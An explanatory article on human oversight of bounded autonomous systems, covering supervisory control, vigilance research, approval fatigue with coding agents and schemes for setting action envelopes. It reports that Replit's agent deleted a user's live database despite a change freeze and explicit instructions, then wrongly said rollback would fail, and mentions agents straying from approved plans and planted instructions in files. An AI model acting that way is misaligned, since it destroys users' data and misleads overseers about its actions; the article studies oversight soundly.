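# Human roles in bounded autonomous systems: setting limits, specifying failure modes and stepping in

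## What bounded autonomy is and what it leaves people to do

A bounded autonomous system acts without a person approving each action, as long as it stays within limits, or bounds, that people have set beforehand. Bounds can govern where, when, how far or how fast the system acts. Examples include a driverless car that serves only certain streets and a trading program with a cap on its positions. Engineers have studied the human role in such systems since at least the 1960s under the name supervisory control, in which a person instructs and monitors an automatic system instead of operating it directly.

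Replit's AI agent, which builds web applications for customers, is a small and fairly clear example of bounded autonomy. Each application has a development database for experiments and a production database for live data. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production database. It can view live data only through a read-only copy. When a customer publishes a new version, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the production database only after the customer approves them.

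People do three jobs here. Replit's engineers set a bound when they barred the agent from writing to live data. They also specified failure modes, which are particular ways a system can go wrong, described in advance. Examples include deleting a column that still holds data and renaming a table without confirming the rename, which deletes the table's contents. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data. The third job is intervention, in which a person changes the course of a running system by restricting it, stopping it, repairing it or taking it over. That job falls largely to the customer, who can switch on editing and correct the live data by hand.

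Replit set new limits on its agent after an accident in July 2025. The agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out the product, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze on all changes was in force, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it still had the technical ability to delete the database. Its replies then wrongly indicated that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

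The freeze was not a real bound, because no mechanism enforced the instruction. Afterwards, Lemkin's first source of information about the damage was the system that had caused it, an awkward position that people in other fields also face.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on human oversight usually classify these arrangements by the person's role. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts, nobody is in a position to stop it, and people receive at most a summary afterwards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes a drift from the first arrangement towards the last. Human approval becomes a bottleneck when a machine can repair a flaw in seconds, and people who approve a reliable system's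 actions all day stop really checking them.

One system can put the same person in several of these positions. Replit's customer is in the loop for structural changes to the live database and on the loop, at most, for everything the agent does in development. OpenAI says users of its coding agent, Codex, separately choose a sandbox mode, which fixes what the agent can touch, and an approval policy, which fixes when it must ask. In a common combination, according to OpenAI, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder by itself, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. A user can also tell it never to ask and leave the sandbox in place. No human is then in the loop, but the sandbox limits the agent as tightly as before. "Human in the loop" describes how often the system asks, though people often use the phrase as if it also described how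 much damage the system could do.

### What a supervisor does

The standard account of the work comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who divides it into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines "teach" as giving commands and adds a separate entry for discovering that the automation has failed or finished. *Automation*, a later short note by Sheridan, lists six functions, with diagnosing problems as a separate step before intervening.

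*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives the most useful definitions of planning and instructing, which together cover the job of setting bounds. Planning is deciding what the computer should control automatically and when to shut it down. Instructing, the report's term for "teaching", is programming those plans into the computer.

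Specifying failure modes is a less obvious part of the list. It falls under instructing, which Sheridan and Hennessy define to include telling the computer to stop some actions when they become abnormal. To give that instruction, a person must first decide what counts as abnormal, and a human monitor can use the same decision to know what to look for. The list also includes intervening, in which the supervisor breaks into the automatic control loop to switch tasks, handle an emergency by hand, or carry out maintenance or repair. Replit provided an example of learning after July 2025, when it changed the bound for every customer because of its experience with one accident.

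Monitoring is not a separate job among the three because people and machines share it. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of a supervisor is an elevator operator who notices a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. That operator can see everything relevant. They argue that the supervisor of a complex process cannot be aware of all events at once, so the system should alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention. The machine then does much of the monitoring, but it can only detect what somebody has described or what its designers have taught it to detect. An escalation, which is the system's own request that a person decide or act, depends on this monitoring, so the system may never make the request if the failure is poorly described.

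The five functions also run at different speeds. Small adjustments happen during monitoring, almost without delay. Intervening leads to new instructions on a middle timescale, and learning changes the plan only at long intervals. An error in a bound can persist through many successful interventions, since correcting it is part of learning, the slowest function.

### Why no system is autonomous without qualification

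In *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a book on military AI, the Dutch human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen argues that autonomy always has limits, so a system can be autonomous even though people plan, instruct and intervene. He borrows the argument from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that the human mind is very small compared with the problems it faces. Simon argued that people build a simplified model of the situation, act rationally within it, and settle for an option that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality, in contrast to the assumption in economic theory that a decision-maker knows the alternatives and their probabilities and picks the best.

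Schraagen starts from a demanding ideal of autonomy, taken from the engineer David Kaber, and relaxes it. Kaber holds that an autonomous agent can keep functioning in its environment (viability), performs without help (independence) and defines its own goals (self-governance). He considers a machine that loses self-governance merely automated, whereas Schraagen would rather say that it has bounded autonomy. Such a machine can sustain a limited set of functions for a limited time, depends on parameters that people established earlier, and pursues goals that people gave it. Like Simon's decision-maker, it relies on a simplified model of the world.

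NATO's official definition of autonomy includes a limit. It defines autonomy as a system's ability to function "within parameters established by programming", without outside intervention, in accordance with desired goals and on the basis of acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of the situation. The definition leaves open who establishes the parameters. Schraagen argues that people must do so at some point, because if other software did it, the same question would arise about that software, and so on without end.

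The close-in naval guns Phalanx and Goalkeeper, developed in the 1970s without any AI, are examples of bounded autonomy. They are a ship's last defence against incoming threats. Operators set minimum and maximum limits for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach, then activate the gun. It then searches for, tracks and fires at whatever matches, with no further command. People supervise it in real time and can physically disable it, but the important human decision comes before activation. Schraagen uses the term "mission autonomy" for decisions about what a system should do and within which constraints, and reserves these for people. "Platform autonomy" is what the machine does within those constraints.

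Linda Eggert, a philosopher writing in the same book, objects that control before activation hardly shows that no control is needed afterwards. Schraagen agrees, and points out that most existing weapons do allow someone to step in. He adds that if a platform did not behave as its constraints were meant to ensure, testing should have revealed it. This second reply is weak, because testers cannot find a mismatch in conditions they never thought to try. Elsewhere in the chapter, Schraagen stresses the gap between a demonstration and real use, and warns of conditions in which an AI system is not robust.

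The analogy with Simon also blurs the distinction between ability and permission. Simon's bound is a limit on ability, while the gun's speed settings limit what it is permitted to do. Schraagen's phrase covers both, but a system can be permitted to do more than it can do correctly. The gun is permitted to fire at anything that matches the profile, and it will destroy a friendly target that matches because it can't tell the difference. Good bounds permit only what the system can do correctly, so whoever sets them has to know the limits of its ability.

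### From approving actions to setting an envelope

Ghanem's July 2026 paper turns the same idea into a working scheme for software security. The scheme has five levels, adapted from an older model that Sheridan helped develop.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | May supply information | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
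| L2, approved autonomy (in the loop) | Prepares an action and executes it after approval | Approve each action on the evidence |
| L3, bounded autonomy (on the loop) | Acts by itself inside a pre-authorised envelope | Set the envelope, veto or halt in real time, check a sample afterwards |
| L4, full autonomy (out of the loop) | Acts by itself | Learn of the action afterwards or not at all |

The levels apply to individual actions rather than whole systems. An AI tester might attack an isolated copy of a program at L3, but touch the live version only at L2, with explicit approval. Ghanem uses "bounded autonomy" for L3 alone, which is narrower than Schraagen's usage and perhaps too narrow, because one of the examples of L4 is automated testing in an environment whose isolation also limits what the system can do.

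In Ghanem's view, most disputes about human oversight are about whether L2 or L3 is meant. Moving from L2 to L3 replaces approval of single actions with an "action envelope", in which an accountable person defines in advance a class of actions that the machine may take at speed, and the limits on them. Every action in the envelope must be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. A typical example is blocking a suspicious source of network traffic with a block that expires automatically. An action outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it. Ghanem sorts actions into levels by criteria such as consequence and reversibility.

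Someone who sets an envelope has to imagine cases that have not happened, which is a different skill from judging a case in front of them. A mistaken approval lets through one bad action, while a mistake in the envelope lets through every bad action of the same kind until somebody notices. One example is the naval gun's profile that a friendly target also matches.

Ghanem also divides "the human" into three roles. The operator performs or approves individual actions at L0 to L2, and must have the competence, information and time to judge them. Ghanem writes that an operator without these should not count as oversight. The supervisor tunes envelopes within policy, watches L3 actions, and can veto or halt them. The accountable owner decides which actions may reach L3 and L4, owns the specification of what the system ought to do, and answers for the outcome at every level. The owner and the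 supervisor thus set bounds together. Specifying failure modes is mainly the owner's job, since a failure is a departure from what the system ought to do. The supervisor is mainly responsible for intervening. Ghanem bases all this on argument, and presents the central claims as hypotheses with a protocol for refuting them.

### Fewer interventions, and harder ones

Bounds prevent some problems, and a system's own recovery mechanisms deal with others. A system self-stabilises when it returns to normal operation after a disturbance without outside help, as when a server automatically withdraws a faulty update. Computer scientists also use the word in a stricter, formal sense. The better a system recovers on its own, the less often people have to step in.

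People handle only the cases that the bounds did not prevent and the system could not repair. So they act less often, but in harder cases and with less preparation. These harder cases may be less extreme than the ones the system handles. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984, automatic safeguards responded to extreme abnormalities by inserting rods or injecting coolant, while the human supervisor handled the follow-up and managed the less threatening failures entirely. Engineers left such work to people partly because nobody could write down the criteria and equations for non-routine situations, which are also the hardest to write procedures or design drills for.

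People become less prepared to take over for two reasons. The first is that they get little practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified it as an irony of automation that reliable systems make takeovers rare and demanding, and leave the person out of practice when one is needed. Schraagen cites a later version by the engineer Mica Endsley, the "automation conundrum", in which better automation makes a successful human takeover less likely. The second reason is that supervisors may not be able to see what the system is doing. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that activity at one layer of a supervisory system tends to be obscure from another. This is efficient in normal operation because it spares the supervisor detail, but during abnormal operation it can make it very difficult to work out what state the system is in.

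## Why people cannot reliably approve every action or watch for rare faults

People can supervise a bounded system by approving each action or by watching it and stepping in. Both require noticing rare problems among many routine events, which people do badly. Psychologists have studied this weakness since the 1940s, and a large experiment in 2026 showed how much it matters with a coding agent.

### An experiment on approval

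By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to show a permission prompt before most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with human reviewers.

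A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no effect because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

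The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, while the classifier caught 800 that the testers approved. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better than someone who had been clicking through all of them, but the experiment did not test this.

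Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. The testers who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even near the start.

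It is unclear how well the 13.6% catch rate describes ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer with a live database at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was obviously dangerous. The catch rate also does not account for refusals of harmless commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. The result also supports a product change that Anthropic was announcing. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these problems to explain fully.

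Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour (Willison, 2026). But in the same post, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which means relying on bounds instead of a reviewer.

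Anthropic's data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

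Many users had already stopped reviewing actions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all approval prompts. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Overly frequent prompts can therefore result in less oversight than infrequent ones.

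### Approving plans instead of commands

Claude Code users reject only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Evidently, they do exercise judgement when asked what the agent should do and how.

One likely reason is that users can tell whether a plan fits what they wanted, and no machine can check that fully without them. A single shell command mostly raises technical questions about its effects, and users have to review it in the middle of other work. This difference supports having people judge goals and approaches while automatic checks screen the individual steps. Setting an envelope of permitted actions in advance uses human judgement in a similar way.

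But users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another method, not because they have spotted a danger, and plans probably give them more to object to than routine commands do. Nobody planted a dangerous plan in Anthropic's experiment, so the 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch bad ones. A sound plan can also be followed by unsound actions if the agent departs from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overlooked this risk by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

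Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, despite a catch rate of 13.6%. This makes more sense if the reviews are few and the reviewer knows why each one matters, since that is a different task from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon. How much better people do at such reviews is not measured here.

### What experienced users do instead

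Users who stop approving actions may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the change of default, examined people who had signed up for Claude Code after mid-September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

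Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people move from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring and stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop). That is plausible, but there are other explanations. A user who approves every step can correct the agent at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Without the prompts, the same correction counts as an interruption, so the rise in interruptions may partly reflect a change in where people make corrections. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approval. People who reach 750 sessions are also an unusual group.

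*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the news site The Decoder, summarises the same data under a heading saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still passed without an interruption.

Users interrupted mostly for ordinary steering, which also weakens the case that they are catching dangerous mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone. An AI model assigned these reasons, so the percentages are rough.

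The number of interventions is also ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both more interruptions by customers and fewer interventions by staff as encouraging signs. Both readings could be right, but if so, the number of interventions alone cannot show whether supervision is good. That would require a count of the faults that supervisors missed, which the usage study does not have.

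People were also less involved in harder tasks. In traffic from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some sign of a person's involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. As Anthropic points out, approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, so the remaining option is to watch the agent as it works.

### Mackworth's clock

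In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He built a simple imitation of the operators' task, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, and the observer had to report each skip. Some people watched for two hours.

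Detection dropped in the first half hour and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a US National Academies book on military crews, puts the fall at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline afterwards, though Shalev calls the initial fall drastic. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The chapter reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

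A half-hour break restored performance completely. In one version of the test, observers also waited for a telephone message. It came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, treat the call as a useful interruption and report that urging people to pay special attention had no effect. This is a problem for any procedure that relies mainly on telling people to stay alert.

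The decline is common but not inevitable. It was small or absent in several experiments that used complex displays with 6 to 36 sources to watch, even over several hours, although observers still missed a fair number of signals. In a test for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, 48 men watched a simulated, highly automated air traffic radar for two hours. Those with 4 or 8 targets on the screen showed no decline, but those with 16 took longer to respond. So a supervisor's attention depends on the display as well as the hours worked, and results from watching a bare clock face do not fully apply to a control room.

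### Why rare faults are easy to miss

Even a rested observer misses more targets when targets are rare. In simulated baggage screening, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this problem from Mackworth's because his signals vanished after a moment, while a screening image stays up until the observer moves on. Wolfe's observers had time to find the target, but they stopped looking too soon or looked at it and let it pass.

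Training does not remove the effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite earlier studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. The stakes in their work are high and the targets are rare. Screening, for example, finds cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women.

Misses can rise for two reasons. The observer may get worse at telling targets from non-targets, or may demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these. Let H be the share of targets that the observer reports, and F the share of non-targets that the observer reports by mistake. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

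- sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- the threshold for reporting, or criterion, is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose an observer reports 84% of targets and falsely reports 16% of non-targets as targets. Sensitivity is about 2 and the criterion is 0. If the observer becomes more reluctant to report a target, hits might fall to 50% and false alarms to about 2%. Sensitivity is still about 2, but misses have roughly tripled, from 16% to 50%.

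When targets are rare, the change is mainly of this second kind, according to Caruso and colleagues. People learn that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer. (The cause is less clear over long watches, and Klein and Feltmate trace a dispute about it back to 1963.) Feedback can strengthen this expectation. In one driving task that Caruso and colleagues review, people became reluctant to report rare hazards only when they were told after each trial whether they had been right.

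People probably learn the same lesson from permission prompts, because almost every approval turns out to be harmless. But rarity alone is unlikely to explain Anthropic's result. Wolfe's searchers knew what they were looking for and still caught 70% of the rare targets, while nobody had told the coding testers to look for anything, and reviewing interrupted the job they were doing.

### Complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem

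Trusting a machine makes people even more likely to miss its faults. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people fly a simplified flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, though it sometimes failed. People caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when it kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them.

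Complacency in this sense comes largely from how people divide their limited attention. People with other work to do check a machine less often when it seems dependable, which is reasonable until the machine fails. Developers who let an agent run while they do something else are in the same position.

People may look at the right screen and still be slow to take over when automation fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people navigation decisions for a car journey, with an automated adviser whose share of the decision-making varied. When the adviser failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They had taken in the information on the screen about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. The losses were smaller with partial automation,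 which left people some of the decisions. Situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next, seems to come partly from making the decisions.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how general the trade-off is. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but it also tended to reduce situation awareness and make people perform worse when the automation failed. These two problems were greatest once the automation moved from presenting information to selecting actions. Bounded autonomous systems are always past that point, because by definition they choose actions without a person approving each one.

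### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper of about five pages on industrial control rooms, describes most of these difficulties. It uses "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defines the term more specifically as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

Some designers consider the human operator unreliable and try to remove that person from the system. Designers make mistakes too, and those mistakes can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, so the operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, often with little support.

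One of those duties is taking over control. Bainbridge points out that experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who is out of practice after years of monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Such operators also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. They need more skill than usual, because a takeover normally happens when something is already wrong.

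To take over, an operator also needs to know how the plant generally behaves and what state it is in now. People develop the general knowledge through use and feedback, and forget it when they stop using it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Working out the plant's current state takes time, so manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act immediately after an alarm doesn't have that time.

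Bainbridge used Mackworth's work to argue that nobody can monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Later experiments found exceptions, so that claim is too strong, but she was right to conclude that an automatic alarm should do the basic monitoring. Someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

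Even with perfect attention, a person monitoring the plant's computer would face what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The plant uses a computer because it can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis a person should overrule it.

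This last argument is strongest where people have no independent way to recognise a bad outcome. A developer who cannot follow a thousand edits may still see at once that an application no longer starts. People who supervise software can test it, an advantage that the operators Bainbridge described often lacked. Testing helps less when an action does harm on the first attempt, such as deleting the only copy of the data.

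### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Bainbridge argued mostly from the psychology of skill, but a medical study offers more direct evidence that experts can lose ability after working with AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

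A fall of six percentage points is large for such experienced doctors, and it came quickly. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors also used AI as an aid during the examination, which is closer to approving suggestions than to supervising an autonomous machine.

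Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim about AI agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that nobody can test an agent for every failure in advance, because agents are built to choose their own steps, so people must judge its actions while it runs. The same person usually has to pursue a goal, approve actions, follow a long, fast-moving record of what the agent is doing, and foresee the consequences. As that person hands more of the work to the agent, their critical thinking and skill at the task decline.

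AI systems could create a feedback loop that the plants Bainbridge wrote about did not have. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on signs of human approval. Tired overseers may approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training that counts those approvals as success would produce more such summaries. Mitchell and colleagues infer this possibility from how such training works, but do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

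The slogan somewhat overstates the evidence. Much of the cited evidence concerns people who use AI to write or think, and some is developers' own accounts of how they feel. It shows harm from delegating a task more clearly than from overseeing one. This distinction may not matter much with coding agents, because the same person delegates and oversees. It would matter for a safety reviewer who keeps doing the underlying work and only occasionally inspects an agent's output.

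Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns material for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions across many steps, and that agents are changing faster than people's habits can. The first point is stronger. Anthropic's usage figures show that people do adapt by changing how they supervise, but not that they catch more faults. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that clearer explanations and better logs would solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but reply that users rarely study explanations in detail and sometimes trust a system too much because it offers one.

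### Which remedies work

There is good evidence that rest counters the decline in detection over time. Besides the recovery in Mackworth's test, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. These results support short watches and rotating people between tasks. But a rested reviewer still expects the next prompt to be harmless, so these measures would not have solved the problem for Anthropic's testers, who caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

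Several obvious ways to help people find rare targets have had little success. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only one raised detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That change was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. Evidence on whether a second searcher helps is mixed, partly because two people tend to miss the same targets.

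Airports already use a related method. Software projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment, the share of real targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra trials with planted targets, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

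The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In another experiment, all the planted targets were one letter, and students got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets led people to look at similar items but not to inspect more of the screen. For supervisors of autonomous systems, planted faults can sharpen attention to failures somebody has already thought of, but there is little reason to expect them to help with new kinds.

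Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planting extra cases with targets is a better use of time than adding a second reader. They gave single observers enough planted cases that targets appeared in 44% of all trials, and compared them with pairs of observers who saw targets in 4%. In the more realistic of two experiments, the planted cases raised both hits and false alarms but left sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Planting cases to lower people's threshold for reporting a target may still be worthwhile where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with an irreversible command.

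Planted faults are perhaps more useful as a measurement. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was a planted fault. Without it, the company would have known that users approve 97% of prompts, but not how many dangerous ones they approve. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and using missed ones to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. The test errors should be clearly separate from the system's real behaviour. Bainbridge warned that if engineers made a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, the operator would stop trusting it.

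Drills help operators keep their skills. Bainbridge thought a crude simulator was enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so she recommended practice in general problem-solving over rehearsed responses to particular faults. She also saw a contradiction in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

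She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that users regularly do their underlying task without AI. The idea is sensible, but neither paper reports a trial of how much manual work is enough. The Polish figures give some reason for caution, because the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell even though those examinations gave them regular practice.

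## How bounds are set, enforced and changed

People are unreliable at approving actions and watching for rare faults, so much of the safety of a bounded autonomous system depends on the limits they set before it starts. Someone has to decide what to restrict and how tightly, then enforce those limits in a way that does not depend on the system behaving well.

### Kinds of bound

The best-known bounds on driverless cars concern operating conditions. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed it to work, and can specify areas, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had opened freeways to its cars in only five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix. In the other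 eight, the cars had to keep to ordinary streets.

Regulators can restrict these conditions further. When public safety requires it, California's Department of Motor Vehicles can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it operates, under the rules in the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

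Bounds on software agents mostly list permitted actions, rather than physical conditions such as roads and weather. An agent might be allowed to read any file but write only in one folder. Other bounds limit an amount, such as the size of a trading program's positions, or a rate, such as how many messages an agent may send in an hour. A time limit makes a permission expire, so that it doesn't last longer than it is needed. Ghanem, for example, proposes a time limit on any approval for an AI tester to attack a live system.

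A bound can also depend on whether people can undo the action. Claude Code may edit files in a user's project without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that the user can review those edits through version control, software that stores earlier versions of code. But version control can restore only what somebody has saved to it, so Claude Code's default rules block commands that would probably discard unsaved changes.

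Most systems need several bounds at once. An agent capped at $100 per purchase can still spend $10,000 over 100 purchases, and one capped only at $10,000 in total can lose the full amount on a single purchase.

### Matching the bound to the action

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much freedom a machine should have in taking a particular action. The table applies them to two actions from his scheme. He assigns the levels in the last row, and the other entries illustrate how the criteria lead to those levels.

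| Criterion | Blocking a network address for an hour | Changing the code that checks passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence: how bad is a wrong action? | Some legitimate users lose access for a while | Attackers may get into any account |
| Reversibility: how fast can people undo it? | The block expires by itself | People can restore the old code, but not undo a break-in |
| Time-criticality: is there too little time for a competent review? | Yes, an attack can succeed in seconds | No, the change can wait a day |
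| Verifiability: can something independent of the acting model check it? | Partly, because logs show whether the attack stopped | Partly, because tests find broken logins but can miss other flaws |
| Adversarial exposure: can an attacker shape what the machine sees? | Yes, by faking a customer's address | Yes, by planting instructions in a file the agent reads |
| Highest permitted level | L3, bounded autonomy | L2, a person approves each action |

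Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Reversibility can change the level of autonomy allowed for an otherwise identical action. A machine may disconnect a live server by itself if the organisation has a tested, automatic way to restore it. Otherwise, a person must approve the step. An organisation can therefore justify more autonomy by improving its ability to undo actions, even if the AI itself doesn't improve.

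When an action must be taken in less time than a competent review takes, human approval is not a real option. The organisation then has to choose between bounded autonomy and not automating the action at all.

Applying the scheme still requires judgement. Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to the accountable owner, so two organisations could reach different results for the same action. The rules can also conflict. An urgent, reversible action qualifies for L3, but an action should go no higher than L1, where the machine only advises, if nothing independent can check it and an attacker can shape its inputs. A network block could meet both descriptions. Ghanem puts it at L3, which seems right for a block that expires within an hour, but much less so for one that lasts until somebody removes it.

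### Leaving time to react

Some bounds work by calling a person, and a person needs time. A limit at the exact point of harm is then too late.

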